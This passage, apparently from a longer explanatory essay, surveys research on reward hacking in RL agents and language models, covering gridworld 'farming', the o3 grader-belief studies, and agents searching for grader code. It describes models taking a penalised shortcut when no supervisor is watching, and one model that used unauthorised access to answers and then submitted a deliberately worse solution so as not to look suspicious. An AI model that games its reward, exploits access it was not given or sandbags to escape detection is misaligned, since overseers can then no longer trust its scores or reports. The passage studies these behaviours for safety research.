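Some agents without a reset instead relieved a need by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, which Metoyer calls *farming*. This is reward hacking, since the agents exploited the scoring rule without changing the needs directly.

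Farming in DoorKey became more common as needs grew faster. With normalisation on, no agent farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At 1/20, the farming agents tried to pick up an object 137 to 184 times in an average episode. This kept one need fairly low while the other two stayed close to their maximum. Their discounted total reward averaged −0.94, although the best solutions yielded at least 0.97 on every layout.

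Farming is the closest thing to addiction in these experiments. The agents kept repeating an act that brought immediate relief, neglected their other needs, and ended up far worse off by their own measure. They also resemble the drug user in the matching model, who is drawn to the option that is more rewarding at the moment even though his average reward falls. But farming doesn't meet Becker and Murphy's definition of addiction, in which a good becomes more attractive with use. Picking up a key makes another pick-up *less* rewarding until the need has grown back.

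The trap also depended on training details. With normalisation off, none of 60 agents farmed at a growth rate of 1/40. In KeyCorridor, many agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all stopped, and every one solved the puzzle.

### Nine predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of tests and reports all of them. Of 23 hypotheses, 9 failed.

Five of these concerned farming. Metoyer expected a formula based on the growth of needs, the discount factor and the size of the reward to predict how many agents would farm. By that formula, a lower discount factor should have cut the number to at most 2 of 10, but it stayed at 7. Metoyer also expected agents to start farming before they had found the goal, but 10 of 20 farmed when they started close to the goal, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise. Larger rewards did not increase farming in the way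 predicted, and farming did not persist in KeyCorridor. In the remaining case, agents that earned a reward only once for each kind of event still counted as farmers, but this was probably a mistake in the definition, because they were only prolonging their episodes.

Three other failed hypotheses concerned the reset. Normalisation did not make repeated pressing more common, since every agent with the reset pressed repeatedly anyway. Agents did not keep pressing when pressing carried a penalty of 0.1. Only 7 of the 77 agents that reached the goal and later failed had partly learned the puzzle before losing it. The last hypothesis was that needs that grow back would make agents learn faster, but they did not.

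The formula's failure is a reason to doubt any account based on payoffs alone, because two agents with the same incentives can end up behaving differently if they learn differently. The experiments covered only two puzzles and one learning method, and a reset was always available. Metoyer calculated the best solutions after the experiments, for an agent that sees the whole grid, but the real agents saw only a small area around them. A setting that encourages random behaviour was the same in every run, so it may have contributed to the aimless wandering.

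### Language models in small worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple test worlds from 2017, into text for language models. In several of these worlds, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. The researchers showed four models the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards.

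In one world, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can tamper by using a bucket that makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden one, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap is only weak evidence that it tried to tamper, because nobody had told the models what the bucket did or what earned a reward.

Another world contains a drug-like flask of whisky, which gives the agent a small reward but makes most of its later actions random. All four models scored between 44 and 48, close to the estimated maximum of 45, so the whisky can't have done them much harm. But the researchers did not train any models in this world, so the models had no chance to form a habit.

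They did train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in four of the other worlds. One is a boat race in which the agent earns reward by entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The two largest of these models learned to step on and off a single tile. They earned about 22 in observed reward, which they were trained on, but almost nothing in hidden reward, which measures progress round the track. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with no training on the task, had earned 24 in observed reward by completing laps. The smaller models' behaviour was reward hacking, but it showed no sign of being self-defeating, because it earned nearly as much observed reward as completing laps.

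In a second world, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut. The researchers tried to prevent this with more precise feedback on individual steps, instructions to explore, a longer record of past moves, and a bonus for varied behaviour, but none of these changes to the training worked. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models were competent enough to find a nearby reward and settled on it before they discovered the safe route. But Metoyer notes that the shortcut also earns more of the reward used in training. A model that explored thoroughly would still have had reason to take it when no supervisor was present.

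The third world is a better example of a trap. An agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water, and it loses a point for every step. The smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, which they seem to have mistaken for the goal. This ended the episode early and lost fewer points than a long, failed search, so training reinforced the mistake. One run of the largest model reached the goal and earned about 45 points.

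This world has no hidden reward, so most of the models failed on the same measure they were trained on. They also had no access to their reward signal. This shows that a learner can get stuck in a bad stable pattern without wireheading, so finding such a pattern in an agent that can wirehead doesn't prove that access to the reward caused it. Metoyer's comparison of agents with and without the reset is much stronger evidence that access is the cause.

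### Models that side with their grader

Modern language models can also learn to reason about the system that scores them. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues reported that models that exploit loopholes can go on to tamper with their own reward, which suggests that practice at one kind of cheating can lead to a more serious kind.

Researchers have more recently investigated the motive behind such behaviour. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to change what versions of o3 believed about their grader. The late version broke a promise far more often if it believed the grader rewarded completing the task. Later versions might just absorb invented documents better, so the researchers also tested trivial coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents attributed one preference to the grader and the opposite preference to users, OpenAI's leadership or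 European law.

Across four stages of training, the models increasingly followed the grader over each of these rivals. Their choices changed much less when the documents set the rivals against each other, so the models probably had not just become more suggestible. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests but weaker and mixed on the other two. In a separate test, where a model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report, the late version's behavior depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early version's did.

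The researchers checked the method on other models, which they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but it gave the wrong answer on three of four tests for a model trained to put users ahead of the grader. The researchers think this model's training was only partly effective, because the original model already tended to favour the grader.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking also seem to reinforce each other. In one coding test, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat for reward shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points in response to the grader's supposed preferences, compared with 33 for the original. The effect was much smaller in another model, Kimi K2.5, where the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

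Some models also try to find out how they will be scored. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, versions of o3 searched for the grader or opened its code in up to a third of samples. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted code meant to reveal hidden tests. Looking up the answers is reward hacking, but it leaves the reward function and its inputs intact, so it isn't tampering in the strict sense.

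In another reported case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers but submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent may lower its score to avoid detection, so checking for unusually high scores does not reliably catch cheating.

None of this looks like addiction. The Geneva mice that kept pressing despite shocks barely responded when the consequences changed, whereas the late version of o3 usually kept or broke its promise according to what it believed the grader rewarded. Such a model is dangerous because it adapts so readily to whatever it thinks will earn a reward.

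### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues suggest that varied training might encourage reward-seeking. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each task has its own useful habit, which starts out 100 times as strong as reward-seeking, and each round of training doubles the strength of whatever earned the reward. After ten rounds on a single task, reward-seeking and that task's habit have both doubled ten times, so the habit is still 100 times as strong. After one round on each of ten tasks, reward-seeking has doubled ten times but each habit has doubled only once, so reward-seeking is about five times as strong as any of them.

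Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring how training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments like this one. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first.

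Developers often respond to a model's bad habit by training it on more kinds of task, but this could strengthen reward-seeking. The added variety should weaken habits that work in only a few kinds of task, but a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will do well in all of them.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did not find the effect when trying to repeat the work of Højmark and colleagues with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training on tasks with checkable answers. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking. Some other feature of o3's training may also matter more than its variety.
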